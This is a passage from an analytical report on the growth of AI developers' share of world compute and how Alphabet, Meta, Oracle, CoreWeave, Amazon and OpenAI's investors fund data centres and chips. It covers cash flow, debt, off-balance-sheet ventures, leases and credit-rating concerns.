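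That leaves more than 7 million H100e. Cloud customers rent many of these chips. These customers include smaller developers of language models and companies that run openly available models instead of paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Others make images and video, do biological research or control robots. Tesla, which trains driving software, reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. Some chips belong to projects that national governments promote to build up their own AI capacity. These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies own most of them, so some of their chips are also available for rent.

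### How quickly the developers' share could grow

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their combined compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

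The result is very sensitive to the growth rates because the share depends on their ratio. In later data from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the doubling time would be shorter if the two developers kept quadrupling their compute and longer if they slowed to tripling it.

| Yearly growth, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yearly growth, world | Time for their share to double |
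|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 years |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 years |
| 3× | 2× | 1.7 years |

The last row measures data-centre power instead of H100e and uses figures from Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis. In a 2026 interview, he said that OpenAI began the year with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with less. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports that he expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. His growth rates support this if they hold, since a share of 18% that grows by half each year reaches about 62% after three years.

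Epoch AI has not published a full estimate of how much compute the developers used in 2026, but their spending suggests that their share grew. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together quadrupled their compute during 2026 while the world total grew 2.6- to 3-fold, they would end the year with 24–28% of the total. However, their spending may have grown faster than their compute, because rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May.

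Anthropic has also started to buy chips. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom expected to supply it with a gigawatt's worth in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this would be about 600,000 chips, which at 2.3 H100e each is about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic used from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. It is less clear who will legally own all of this capacity, because an outside developer is building at least one of the data centres.

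Two things could stop the developers' share from getting close to 100%. Cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have to pay those customers to give it up. Anthropic did this in May 2026, when it agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre for part of a $15 billion yearly bill. The two developers also need revenue or new investment to grow faster than everyone else, and would have to slow down if either fell short.

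If developers came to use most of the world's chips, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total. You calculates that for their compute to quadruple every year, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. Even if spending stopped growing, developers' compute would keep growing for several years, because each year's purchases would add newer and faster chips to those already running.

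## Alphabet: from spending its own profits to raising outside money

Alphabet owns more AI computing power than any other company. Through 2025, the cash from its own business, mostly search advertising, more than covered its capital spending. In 2026 its capital spending exceeded that cash, and in the first nine months Alphabet raised about $147 billion from lenders and new shareholders, more than the $132 billion it spent on property and equipment.

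### Cash flow and capital spending since 2023

The yearly figures below come from Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US markets regulator. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to June. The third-quarter results come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

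| | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $101.7bn | $32.3bn | $69.5bn |
| 2024 | $125.3bn | $52.5bn | $72.8bn |
| 2025 | $164.7bn | $91.4bn | $73.3bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | $45.8bn | $35.7bn | $10.1bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $39.1bn | $44.9bn | −$5.8bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |

Alphabet's capital spending almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, but its free cash flow barely changed because operating cash flow grew by about the same amount. Alphabet still borrowed in 2025, mainly because it was returning so much to shareholders. In the first half of that year, its free cash flow was $24.3 billion, and it spent $28.3 billion on share buybacks and $5 billion on dividends. It has not bought back any shares in 2026.

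Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operating cash flow grew 13% while its capital spending more than doubled. The spending figures also lag deliveries. At the end of June, Alphabet had $29.1 billion of property and equipment on its books that it had not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

### The third quarter of 2026

Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter, to $40.6 billion, but its operating cash flow fell 13%. Rijo traces most of the gap to working capital, the money tied up in things like unsold stock and unpaid customer bills. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion of cash, whereas it had released $3.8 billion a year earlier.

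A $5.2 billion payment of a European antitrust fine and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory contributed to the negative free cash flow, which would have been about −$0.7 billion without them. The fine is a one-off, but the inventory increase probably isn't, because Alphabet has started selling complete systems of its TPU chips to customers who install them in their own buildings. Chips for its own data centres count as capital spending and chips for sale count as inventory, and both reduce free cash flow. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion in December to $13.3 billion in September. The company expects to record most of the revenue from these sales in 2027, so some of this cash should come back.

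### What Alphabet has promised to buy and rent

The $51.4 billion of capital spending is money Alphabet has already paid. Its promises for later years are about 20 times as large.

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, $113 billion more than in June. These are mostly long-term contracts for chips, servers and components, with smaller amounts for electricity and video rights. According to the June filing, Alphabet owed $200.7 billion of the $811 billion it had then committed within a year, and it expected to complete the supply and content contracts generally by 2030. The energy contracts, some of which run until 2054, generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of power whether or not it uses it. Part of the $924 billion won't become capital spending because it buys components for the TPU systems that Alphabet sells.

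A further $152 billion covers leases that have not begun and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the leases alone, for data centres and energy, come to $130.5 billion, up from $85.2 billion in June. Alphabet pays nothing on them until the buildings are ready. The leases it had signed by June start between 2026 and 2031, run for one to 26 years, and cannot be cancelled by Alphabet.

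Alphabet has also promised up to $98.5 billion to support other companies' data centres and power equipment, which it pays only if those companies default. If they do, it can take over the leases for its own use or sublet the space, which limits its loss as long as someone still wants the capacity. The comparable maximum in June was $51.4 billion, so it almost doubled in three months.

Against these promises, Alphabet has a revenue backlog of $567.7 billion, the value of signed customer contracts for services it has yet to deliver. The backlog was just over $460 billion in the spring, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Alphabet will collect this money only if its customers can pay, and it finances some of them. For example, $16.8 billion of the backlog is a contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

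### The share sale of June 2026

News reports in June put Alphabet's capital raise at $80 billion. The filing confirms the raise but shows that Alphabet received $49.6 billion that month and arranged to sell up to $40 billion more over time. The $80 billion would fit a plan to sell $40 billion at once and $40 billion over time, with Alphabet later enlarging the first sale.

Public investors bought 58 million ordinary shares for $20.5 billion. An affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment conglomerate, bought another 28 million for $10 billion in a private sale. The remaining $19 billion came from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend for about three years and then turns into ordinary shares.

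This preferred stock pays a dividend of 6.25% a year, which Alphabet may pay in cash or in shares, and converts into ordinary Class A or Class C shares in May 2029. Each $1,000 of the Class A version converts into 2.816 shares if the share price is then about $355 or lower, 2.252 shares if it is about $444 or higher, and $1,000 worth of shares if it is in between. Investors therefore bear the loss if the share price falls, and give up part of the gain if it rises, in return for the dividend. The dividends cost Alphabet about $1.2 billion a year, and it never has to repay the $19 billion in cash. Alphabet also paid banks $1 billion for options that reduce the number of extra shares it has to issue if the price rises.

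Alphabet intends to use the $40 billion programme mainly to cover income tax on the shares it gives employees as pay. It withholds some of those shares and pays the employees' tax in cash, which took most of the $12.1 billion it spent on share awards in the first half of 2026. It had sold nothing under the programme by the end of June, but the $12.4 billion of shares it sold in the third quarter were probably part of it.

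Alphabet sold its own shares to raise money even though it reported a profit of $112 billion in a single quarter, because most of that profit was not cash. The profit included $99 billion of gains on shares that it still held in other companies, mainly SpaceX and a private company. Alphabet's operating cash flow that quarter was $39.1 billion.

| Cash in, January–June 2026 | | Cash out, January–June 2026 | |
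|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $84.9bn | Capital spending | $80.6bn |
| Borrowing, after repayments | $51.0bn | Acquisitions | $33.7bn |
| Ordinary shares | $30.5bn | Stakes in private companies, net | $20.4bn |
| Preferred stock | $19.1bn | Employee share awards | $12.1bn |
| Sales of stakes in subsidiaries | $3.8bn | Marketable securities, net | $9.8bn |
| | | Dividends and other | $7.4bn |
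| | | Added to cash | $25.2bn |
| Total | $189.2bn | Total | $189.2bn |

Operating cash flow still exceeded capital spending by $4.3 billion in those six months. The outside money let Alphabet build up a reserve while paying for everything else, including the $29.5 billion purchase of Wiz, a cloud security company. That reserve looks small beside Alphabet's purchase commitments, because the $200.7 billion due within a year was more than its operating cash flow over the previous 12 months, about $186 billion.

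Alphabet says it will use the June proceeds for general corporate purposes, including AI infrastructure. It does not explain why it sold shares instead of borrowing more, but its debt had been growing quickly. Long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion in six months, and quarterly interest costs rose from $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion in a year. It borrowed in six currencies, and one of its bonds matures in 2126. In the third quarter it issued another $28.7 billion of notes.

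### How spending becomes cost

The third quarter's purchases show how depreciation spreads the cost of servers. Almost all of the $51.4 billion went on technical infrastructure, so treating the whole sum that way gives only a slight overestimate:

- Servers and networking: 65% of $51.4 billion is $33.4 billion.
- Depreciation over six years: $33.4 billion ÷ 6 is about $5.6 billion a year, or $1.4 billion a quarter.
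- Depreciation if the servers lasted only four years: about $2.1 billion a quarter.

The servers reduce cash by $33.4 billion now and profit by $1.4 billion in each of the next 24 quarters. This depreciation charge starts only when the equipment is ready for use, so some of it has not started yet. The other $18 billion went on data centres, which add between $0.1 billion and $0.6 billion to the quarterly charge, depending on how long they last.

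Alphabet's total depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4 billion, up 49% from a year earlier, while capital spending rose 114%. Depreciation will keep climbing even if spending stops growing. If Alphabet bought $33.4 billion of servers every quarter for six years, it would be depreciating 24 quarters of purchases at once, and server depreciation alone would reach $33.4 billion a quarter. That is about four times the company's current total depreciation and more than 80% of its third-quarter operating income. To keep its profit margins, Alphabet would need much more revenue from the same machines.

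### Where the capacity goes

Alphabet does not publish how it divides its chips, but Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models used 46% of the chips running at the end of 2025. Alphabet's accounts are another source, since it generally charges each division for shared infrastructure according to usage, headcount or revenue.

Google Cloud is the fastest-growing of these divisions. Its revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). On Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said existing customers were using over 50% more than they had committed to. Cloud's operating income tripled to $8.8 billion in the second quarter, after its share of infrastructure costs.

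Alphabet reports DeepMind's work on general AI models in a group of central costs that it does not charge to any division. This group lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter, up from $3.4 billion a year earlier. Most of the loss came from shared AI research, including its computing costs. When search or Cloud runs the finished models, the division using them generally bears the cost.

Search, YouTube and advertising use AI too, and they fund most of Alphabet's spending on it. The division that contains them earned $39.5 billion in operating income in the second quarter, compared with $40.8 billion for Alphabet as a whole. Cloud's profit only slightly exceeded the combined central costs and losses on ventures such as self-driving cars.

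Alphabet's advertising business is the main source of money for new chips, and its growth is slowing. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after the third-quarter results, the worst trading day in its history. At a lower share price, the company must issue more shares to raise the same amount.

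### Amazon and Microsoft

The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209.1 billion in the 12 months to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. Alphabet and Amazon account for about three-quarters of the fall.

| | Alphabet | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | $51.4bn | $78.7bn | $45.2bn |
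| Free cash flow, 12 months to September 2025 | about $73bn | $14.8bn | part of about $121bn, with Meta |
| Free cash flow, 12 months to September 2026 | $19.7bn | −$42.4bn | part of about $85bn, with Meta |
| Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | negative | negative | positive |
| Need for borrowing or other outside money | raised about $147bn in nine months | must cover a $42.4bn shortfall from savings, borrowing or sales of assets | none for capital spending |

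The figures for Microsoft and Meta are Fitzgerald's totals minus the figures for the other two companies. The capital-spending row is also not strictly comparable, because it includes finance leases for Amazon and Microsoft but not for Alphabet.

Amazon started with much less spare cash than Alphabet and now has a much larger cash shortfall. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan", but conceded that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years. Microsoft is the only one of the four companies whose free cash flow was not negative in the third quarter, partly because it acquires some equipment through finance leases, which require no cash upfront.

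### How far "funded from profits" still holds

Alphabet's own business still pays for most of its computing capacity. Its operating cash flow was three times its capital spending in 2023, but covered 96% of it in the first nine months of 2026 and 82% in the third quarter. If Alphabet had not already signed contracts for much of what it plans to buy, it could cut spending and generate spare cash again within months.

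The share of capital spending that operating cash flow covers will probably fall further. Alphabet's forecast implies capital spending of $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. If operating cash flow that quarter matched the $52.4 billion of the fourth quarter of 2025, the highest quarterly figure in the past two years, it would cover 72–83% of that spending. Free cash flow for 2026 would then be between −$15 billion and −$26 billion, the first negative year since the spending began to climb.

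Alphabet's capital spending would reach about $270 billion in 2027 if it grew by 35%, the low end of the growth Fitzgerald thinks likely for the four companies together. Alphabet would have to increase its operating cash flow by about half in one year to pay for that without outside money. Its operating cash flow grew 31% in 2025 and 13% in the first nine months of 2026.

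## Meta and Oracle: data centres financed by lenders and outside investors

Meta and Oracle have arranged for investment funds and lenders to pay for data centres that the two companies will rent, whereas Alphabet still owns the data centres it builds with outside money. Meta wants the space for its own AI work. Oracle fills the buildings with chips and rents out the computing capacity, and its largest customer by far is OpenAI. Lenders to Meta's projects therefore depend on a profitable advertising company, while lenders to Oracle's depend indirectly on OpenAI, a startup that spends more than it earns.

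### Meta's ventures in Louisiana and Texas

In October 2025 Meta moved Hyperion, a campus it was building in Louisiana, into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a US investment firm. In July 2026 it moved a campus in El Paso, Texas, into a joint venture with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Most of the terms below come from Meta's announcements of the two deals (Meta, 2025; Meta, 2026).

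| | Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Expected development cost | about $27bn | about $14bn |
| Meta's 20% of that cost | $5.4bn | $2.8bn |
| Borrowing | $26bn (sought in September 2025) | $12.5bn |
| Expected start of leases | 2029 | 2028 |
| First lease term | four years | four years |
| Extensions | yes | up to 20 years in total |
| Meta's guarantee | first 16 years, with a cap | first 16 years, about $13bn at the start |

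According to the El Paso announcement, Meta put land and half-built structures worth about $2.3 billion into the venture. BlackRock's funds put in about $4.9 billion in cash, and the venture then paid Meta about $1 billion. That left $6.2 billion in the venture, of which Meta had supplied $1.3 billion, close to the agreed 20%. Meta and BlackRock's funds pay the remaining costs in the same proportion. In Louisiana, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion and Meta took out about $3 billion, so in both places Meta recovered some of what it had already spent.

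Much of the outside money is borrowed. PIMCO, a large bond investor, and several others bought the debt that paid for part of Blue Owl's share. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. In El Paso, the $12.5 billion of debt is larger than BlackRock's $11.2 billion share of the development cost, so some of the debt must pay for other things, probably including interest in the years before Meta starts paying rent.

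The outside investors are paying for the longest-lasting parts of a data centre. The combined cost of $41 billion covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network connections, but not servers. At Alphabet's 65:35 split between servers and data centres, $41 billion of data centres would need about $76 billion of servers, which Meta would have to buy or rent separately.

Meta also calls El Paso an investment of over $10 billion "from Meta". Meta's share of the development cost is $2.8 billion, so the larger figure must either include something else, perhaps servers, or count most of the venture's cost as Meta's own.

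### What appears in Meta's accounts

The debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet because Meta treats the ventures as separate companies that it does not control. Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* calls the Louisiana deal a turning point in large technology companies' use of such ventures. Meta had $83.7 billion of debt and $90.3 billion of cash and securities in mid-2026, according to the brokerage platform Longport. Adding the $26 billion and the $12.5 billion would raise Meta's debt to about $122 billion.

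Whether Meta should include the Louisiana venture in its accounts is a matter of judgement. Under US rules, a company has to include a venture if it directs the activities that matter most to the venture's results and also stands to bear a significant part of the gains or losses. Meta owns only 20%, but it manages construction, runs the property, occupies the whole site and guarantees part of its value. EY, Meta's auditor, listed the arrangement as a key audit matter, according to GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). Auditors use that label for judgements they found especially hard to assess. It does not mean EY thought Meta's accounting was wrong.

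The outside investors' 80%, about $32.8 billion, also stays out of Meta's capital spending. Fitzgerald does not know whether Meta's own 20% will appear there or only as an investment on the balance sheet. Spread over several years, the omitted amount makes little difference to the four companies' total capital spending, but it matters for Meta's cash. Meta could not have paid for the buildings from its free cash flow, which was only $784 million in the second quarter and negative in the third.

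Once the leases start, Meta has to record only the payments it is reasonably certain to make, which for a four-year lease with options may be just four years' rent. It adds only the part of the guarantee that it will probably have to pay. Meta has also signed far larger leases with other landlords. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* cites $279 billion in leases from Meta's mid-2026 quarterly filing, more than three times Meta's debt.

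### If Meta moves out

Meta can leave after four years, but the investors need much longer to get their money back, so Meta provides a residual value guarantee. If it leaves El Paso in the first 16 years and certain conditions are met, Meta pays up to the difference between the campus's value at that time and a threshold that starts at about $13 billion and falls over time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta leaves after eight years, when the threshold has fallen to $10 billion and the outside investors still owe lenders $9.5 billion. If the campus is worth $12 billion, Meta pays nothing. If it is worth $6 billion, Meta pays the $4 billion difference. If Meta cannot pay, or the conditions for payment are not met, the owners and their lenders have only the $6 billion campus. BlackRock's funds lose their stake first, and the lenders bear the remaining loss.

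The starting threshold is slightly above the $12.5 billion of debt, which suggests that the parties set it to protect the lenders. It is also more than 90% of the development cost. Meta can therefore leave without paying in a strong market, because someone else will want the building, but it has to make up the loss in a slump, when it is most likely to want to leave. After 16 years the guarantee ends, and the owners and any lenders they have not repaid bear the risk of a fall in value.

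### Oracle's contract with OpenAI

Oracle made its name in database software, and renting out computing infrastructure brought in only 27% of its revenue in the year to May 2026. In September 2025, news reports said OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing capacity from Oracle, over roughly five years according to the Wall Street Journal. In *OpenAI signs large cloud infrastructure deal with Oracle Cloud*, Shih (2025) noted that the news came just as Oracle disclosed that its backlog had grown by more than $300 billion in one quarter.

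The backlog, which Oracle calls remaining performance obligations, stood at $664 billion at the end of August 2026. S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating agency, estimated in July that OpenAI accounted for about half of the backlog, then $638 billion. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of the August figure at about 45%. Both estimates come to about $300 billion, which matches the reported contract and is more than four times Oracle's revenue in its last financial year. OpenAI's share is falling because Oracle has signed other customers, not because the contract has shrunk.

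### How Oracle pays for the capacity

Oracle's latest results cover June to August 2026. The cash-flow figures below come from Oracle (2026), and the earlier backlog figures come from its September and March announcements.

| Quarter ending | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Large customer prepayments | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $8.1bn | $8.5bn | −$0.4bn | 0 | $455bn |
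| November 2025 | $2.1bn | $12.0bn | −$10.0bn | 0 | about $524bn |
| February 2026 | $7.2bn | $18.6bn | −$11.5bn | 0 | $553bn |
| May 2026 | $14.6bn | $16.5bn | −$1.9bn | $4.6bn | $638bn |
| August 2026 | $23.1bn | $28.5bn | −$5.4bn | $11.4bn | $664bn |

Oracle's free cash flow appears to improve in 2026, but most of the improvement comes from customer prepayments, which Oracle counts as operating cash flow. Without them, free cash flow in the latest quarter would have been −$16.8 billion, the worst of the five quarters. The prepayments are real cash on which Oracle pays no bank interest, but it owes those customers computing capacity and cannot collect the same money again later.

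Oracle has been trying to shift more of the cost onto customers. Some prepay for the chips, and others buy chips themselves and have Oracle install and run them. Oracle reported in June that these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware. In March 2026 Doug Kehring, then Oracle's finance chief, described the aim as an "uncoupling" of capital spending from the capital Oracle has to raise (Fortune, 2026). Chips that customers supply don't count toward Oracle's capital spending, but if the customer is a startup, its own investors may be paying for them.

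Oracle raised the rest from lenders and shareholders. In the year to May 2026 it raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity. In the following quarter it sold another $20 billion of shares. Without that sale, its cash would have fallen by about $12 billion. It also repaid $4.2 billion of debt that quarter, and its borrowings fell slightly to $125.3 billion.

Leases add more to Oracle's obligations than borrowing does. Oracle usually rents the buildings from developers, who borrow to build them. The table's figures for leases that have begun come from Equibles, a website that extracts data from company filings. The last two figures come from S&P's July report, as described by PPC Land, a trade news site.

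| Oracle's obligation | Amount | On its balance sheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other borrowing | $125.3bn | yes |
| Finance leases | $9.2bn | yes |
| Operating leases that have begun | $34.6bn | yes |
| Leases that have not begun | $260bn | no |
| Other purchase obligations, mostly for power | $13bn | no |

Only $169 billion of this appears on the balance sheet. The $260 billion is rent that Oracle will pay over many years, so it isn't comparable with debt due sooner, and a little of it may have moved into the rows above since S&P's report. CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* records a rise in these commitments from $100 billion to $248 billion in the three months to November 2025. Oracle disclosed the $248 billion in its full quarterly filing, a day after its earnings release and call with analysts (Bryant 2025, *Oracle’s $248 Billion Rent is Next AI ‘Bombshell'*).

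### If OpenAI stops paying

Those leases run for 15 to 19 years, according to the filing that TechRadar quotes. If OpenAI's contract lasts about five years, Oracle will have to find a customer for the remaining 10 or more, even if OpenAI pays in full. Oracle (2026) told shareholders in its annual report that its lease terms typically don't match its customer contracts. If an important customer could not pay, Oracle could be left with the space, the equipment and the associated financing without the revenue to cover them.

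Oracle's shareholders would take the first loss, including the investors who bought the $20 billion of new shares. Oracle would keep whatever customers had prepaid, but it would still owe the rent and its interest, which came to $1.4 billion in the latest quarter. Its older software business would help to pay, since customers spend almost $5 billion a quarter on support, an amount that has barely changed in over a year. Oracle's bondholders would lose money only if the software profits and the income from new tenants did not cover what Oracle owed.

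Landlords and their lenders are next in line for losses, because Oracle pays the rent whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle. Some of these lenders may already face losses. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for a data centre in New Mexico was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar. At that price, the loan would be worth about $1.8 billion less than its face value, although a lender that holds it to maturity would still be repaid in full if Oracle keeps paying.

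The size of any loss depends on how easily Oracle could find new tenants. In 2026 it could probably do so quickly, since rents for AI chips were rising. But OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump, when other AI startups would be short of money too. S&P adds that Oracle faces more competition in renting out capacity, from SpaceX and possibly Meta.

### CoreWeave: borrowing against chips and contracts

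CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, relies on borrowed money more directly than either Meta or Oracle. It first signs a customer to a multi-year contract. A subsidiary then borrows most of the price of the chips, and the lenders take the chips and the customer's payments as security. CoreWeave uses the payments to repay the loan and can repeat the process with a new subsidiary and contract. An early example was a $2.3 billion loan in August 2023, led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone.

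These lenders care more about the customer's credit than about CoreWeave's. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for its 2025 share listing. Lenders have little reason to doubt that Microsoft can pay, but OpenAI is a riskier customer.

Because chips age quickly, lenders want their money back within a few years. Suppose a CoreWeave subsidiary borrows $800 million to buy $1 billion of chips and repays the loan in equal parts over five years. If the customer defaults after two years, the subsidiary still owes $480 million. If the lenders can sell the chips for $600 million, they get all their money back. If the chips fetch only $300 million, the lenders are $180 million short and have to rely on any guarantee from CoreWeave. Oracle could draw on its software business and Meta on its advertising, but CoreWeave has little income apart from renting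 out computing capacity, so one large default could hurt its shareholders and several groups of lenders at once.

### Official warnings and the companies' reply

Central banks have warned mainly about how much the industry may borrow. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited forecasts that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that, with this much borrowing, a fall in AI share prices could also cause losses on loans. In January 2026 BIS economists estimated that private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, already had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, and that the sum could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. These loans are harder to track than bonds because they rarely trade. Vamvakidis and Wu, writing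 for the IMF, were more concerned about circular financing.

Rating agencies have examined individual borrowers, especially Oracle. Reuters' *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts* (2025) reported the first concerns within weeks of the OpenAI deal, though Moody's did not change Oracle's rating. On July 9, 2026, S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, and said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required". S&P had forecast $60 billion of capital spending for the year to May 2027, but Oracle had told investors to expect $90–95 billion. S&P now expects Oracle's free cash flow to be nearly −$42 billion that year, even after customer prepayments.

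A further cut would make Oracle's bonds junk, and some funds that are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt would have to sell them. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* that bond investors were already pricing the debt closer to junk in July. According to Dubitsky, the annual cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default had reached about $300,000 by November 12, up from under $60,000 a year earlier. Dubitsky is a long-standing critic who thinks the rating should be six notches lower, and his estimate of Oracle's debt relative to its earnings is about double S&P's. The insurance price is better evidence than his estimate because investors with money at stake set it, though it also reflects how nervous they are about AI in general.

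Oracle responds that demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply. In its September results, it reported delivering more than 300,000 chips since the end of May and signing over $30 billion of new AI contracts, none of which would require it to raise extra capital. In March it said that its large customers' finances had strengthened. In February, after doubts arose about Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI, Oracle wrote on X that it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments". Fortune (2026) reported that Oracle's shares fell anyway. Meta says its ventures let it build faster and keep its options open.

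S&P agrees with Oracle about current demand and treats the prepayments as a sign of more careful financial policy, but it sees that demand as weaker evidence of future revenue than Oracle does. OpenAI could want all the capacity Oracle builds and still be unable to pay for it, and S&P thinks demand could reverse if frontier developers lose access to outside money or stop selling their services below cost. Its main forecast is more favourable, with Oracle's cash shortfall peaking in the year to May 2027 and free cash flow turning positive by fiscal 2029. S&P could cut the rating again if it no longer expects this, or if it expects Oracle's debt to stay above 4.5 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It expects the ratio to be around the mid-fours this financial year, so Oracle has very little room to borrow more without exceeding that threshold.

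## OpenAI's $122 billion round, investor by investor

OpenAI, the customer on which much of Oracle's expansion depends, announced a $110 billion funding round in February 2026 and closed it at $122 billion on March 31. Investors valued the company at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised 90% of the total. Amazon and Nvidia supply OpenAI with computing capacity or chips, and a SoftBank subsidiary is developing a large data centre for it. OpenAI seems to have received less than half of the $122 billion by the day the round closed.

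### What each investor promised and paid

The investors' own filings and announcements are detailed for Amazon and SoftBank but vague for Nvidia, so some of the table is inference.

| Investor | Promised | Paid at closing | Later payments and conditions | Paid by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50bn | $15bn | $35bn when OpenAI listed its shares or met a milestone, or earlier if Amazon chose | $50bn |
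| Nvidia | $30bn | undisclosed, probably under $18bn | no published dates | undisclosed |
| SoftBank | $30bn | $10bn | $10bn on July 1 and $10bn on October 1 | $20bn, or $30bn if the October payment went ahead |
| Others | $12bn | probably all | none reported | probably $12bn |
| Total | $122bn | $25bn confirmed, at most about $55bn | | $70bn confirmed, at most $122bn |

When the round closed, The Information noted that the $122 billion consisted of commitments and that much of the cash would arrive later. According to heise's *Record Funding*, the last $12 billion came from investment firms and from wealthy people who bought through their banks. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) also lists Microsoft among the participants, so Microsoft's undisclosed contribution must be part of that $12 billion.

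Amazon's investment had the most complicated terms, which it set out in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing to the US markets regulator. It had to buy $15 billion of preferred shares on March 31. It could buy another $35 billion at any time, and had to buy whatever was left if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or met certain milestones. That obligation would lapse at the end of 2028. Amazon removed the milestones from the public copy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) refers to a technological milestone, which heise, citing Bloomberg, identifies as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His statement doesn't quite rule out a payment that AGI would trigger.

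Amazon paid quickly, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion by the end of July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon did not explain the timing. The second-quarter payment was probably voluntary, because Amazon bought only some of the remaining shares. According to GeekWire, meeting the milestone would have forced it to buy all of them within five business days. Amazon had little to gain by paying early, since its price was fixed, so either OpenAI wanted the money or the milestone was met in the summer. Amazon's free cash flow was negative even without these payments, which do not count as capital spending because they bought shares.

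SoftBank paid with borrowed money. In March it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to repay by selling assets or taking on longer-term debt (SoftBank, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It drew $10 billion for the April payment and another $10 billion for the July one (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). Banks therefore supplied at least $20 billion of the money OpenAI raised as equity. SoftBank must repay them even if its OpenAI investment loses value, so its shareholders would bear any loss first.

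### Nvidia's $30 billion: cash or capacity

Reports of Nvidia's investment often mention computing capacity alongside the money. GMT8 Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang Renxun* (2026), for example, describes 3 gigawatts for running models and 2 gigawatts for training as part of the same agreement. Readers could infer that Nvidia was paying for its OpenAI shares with chips.

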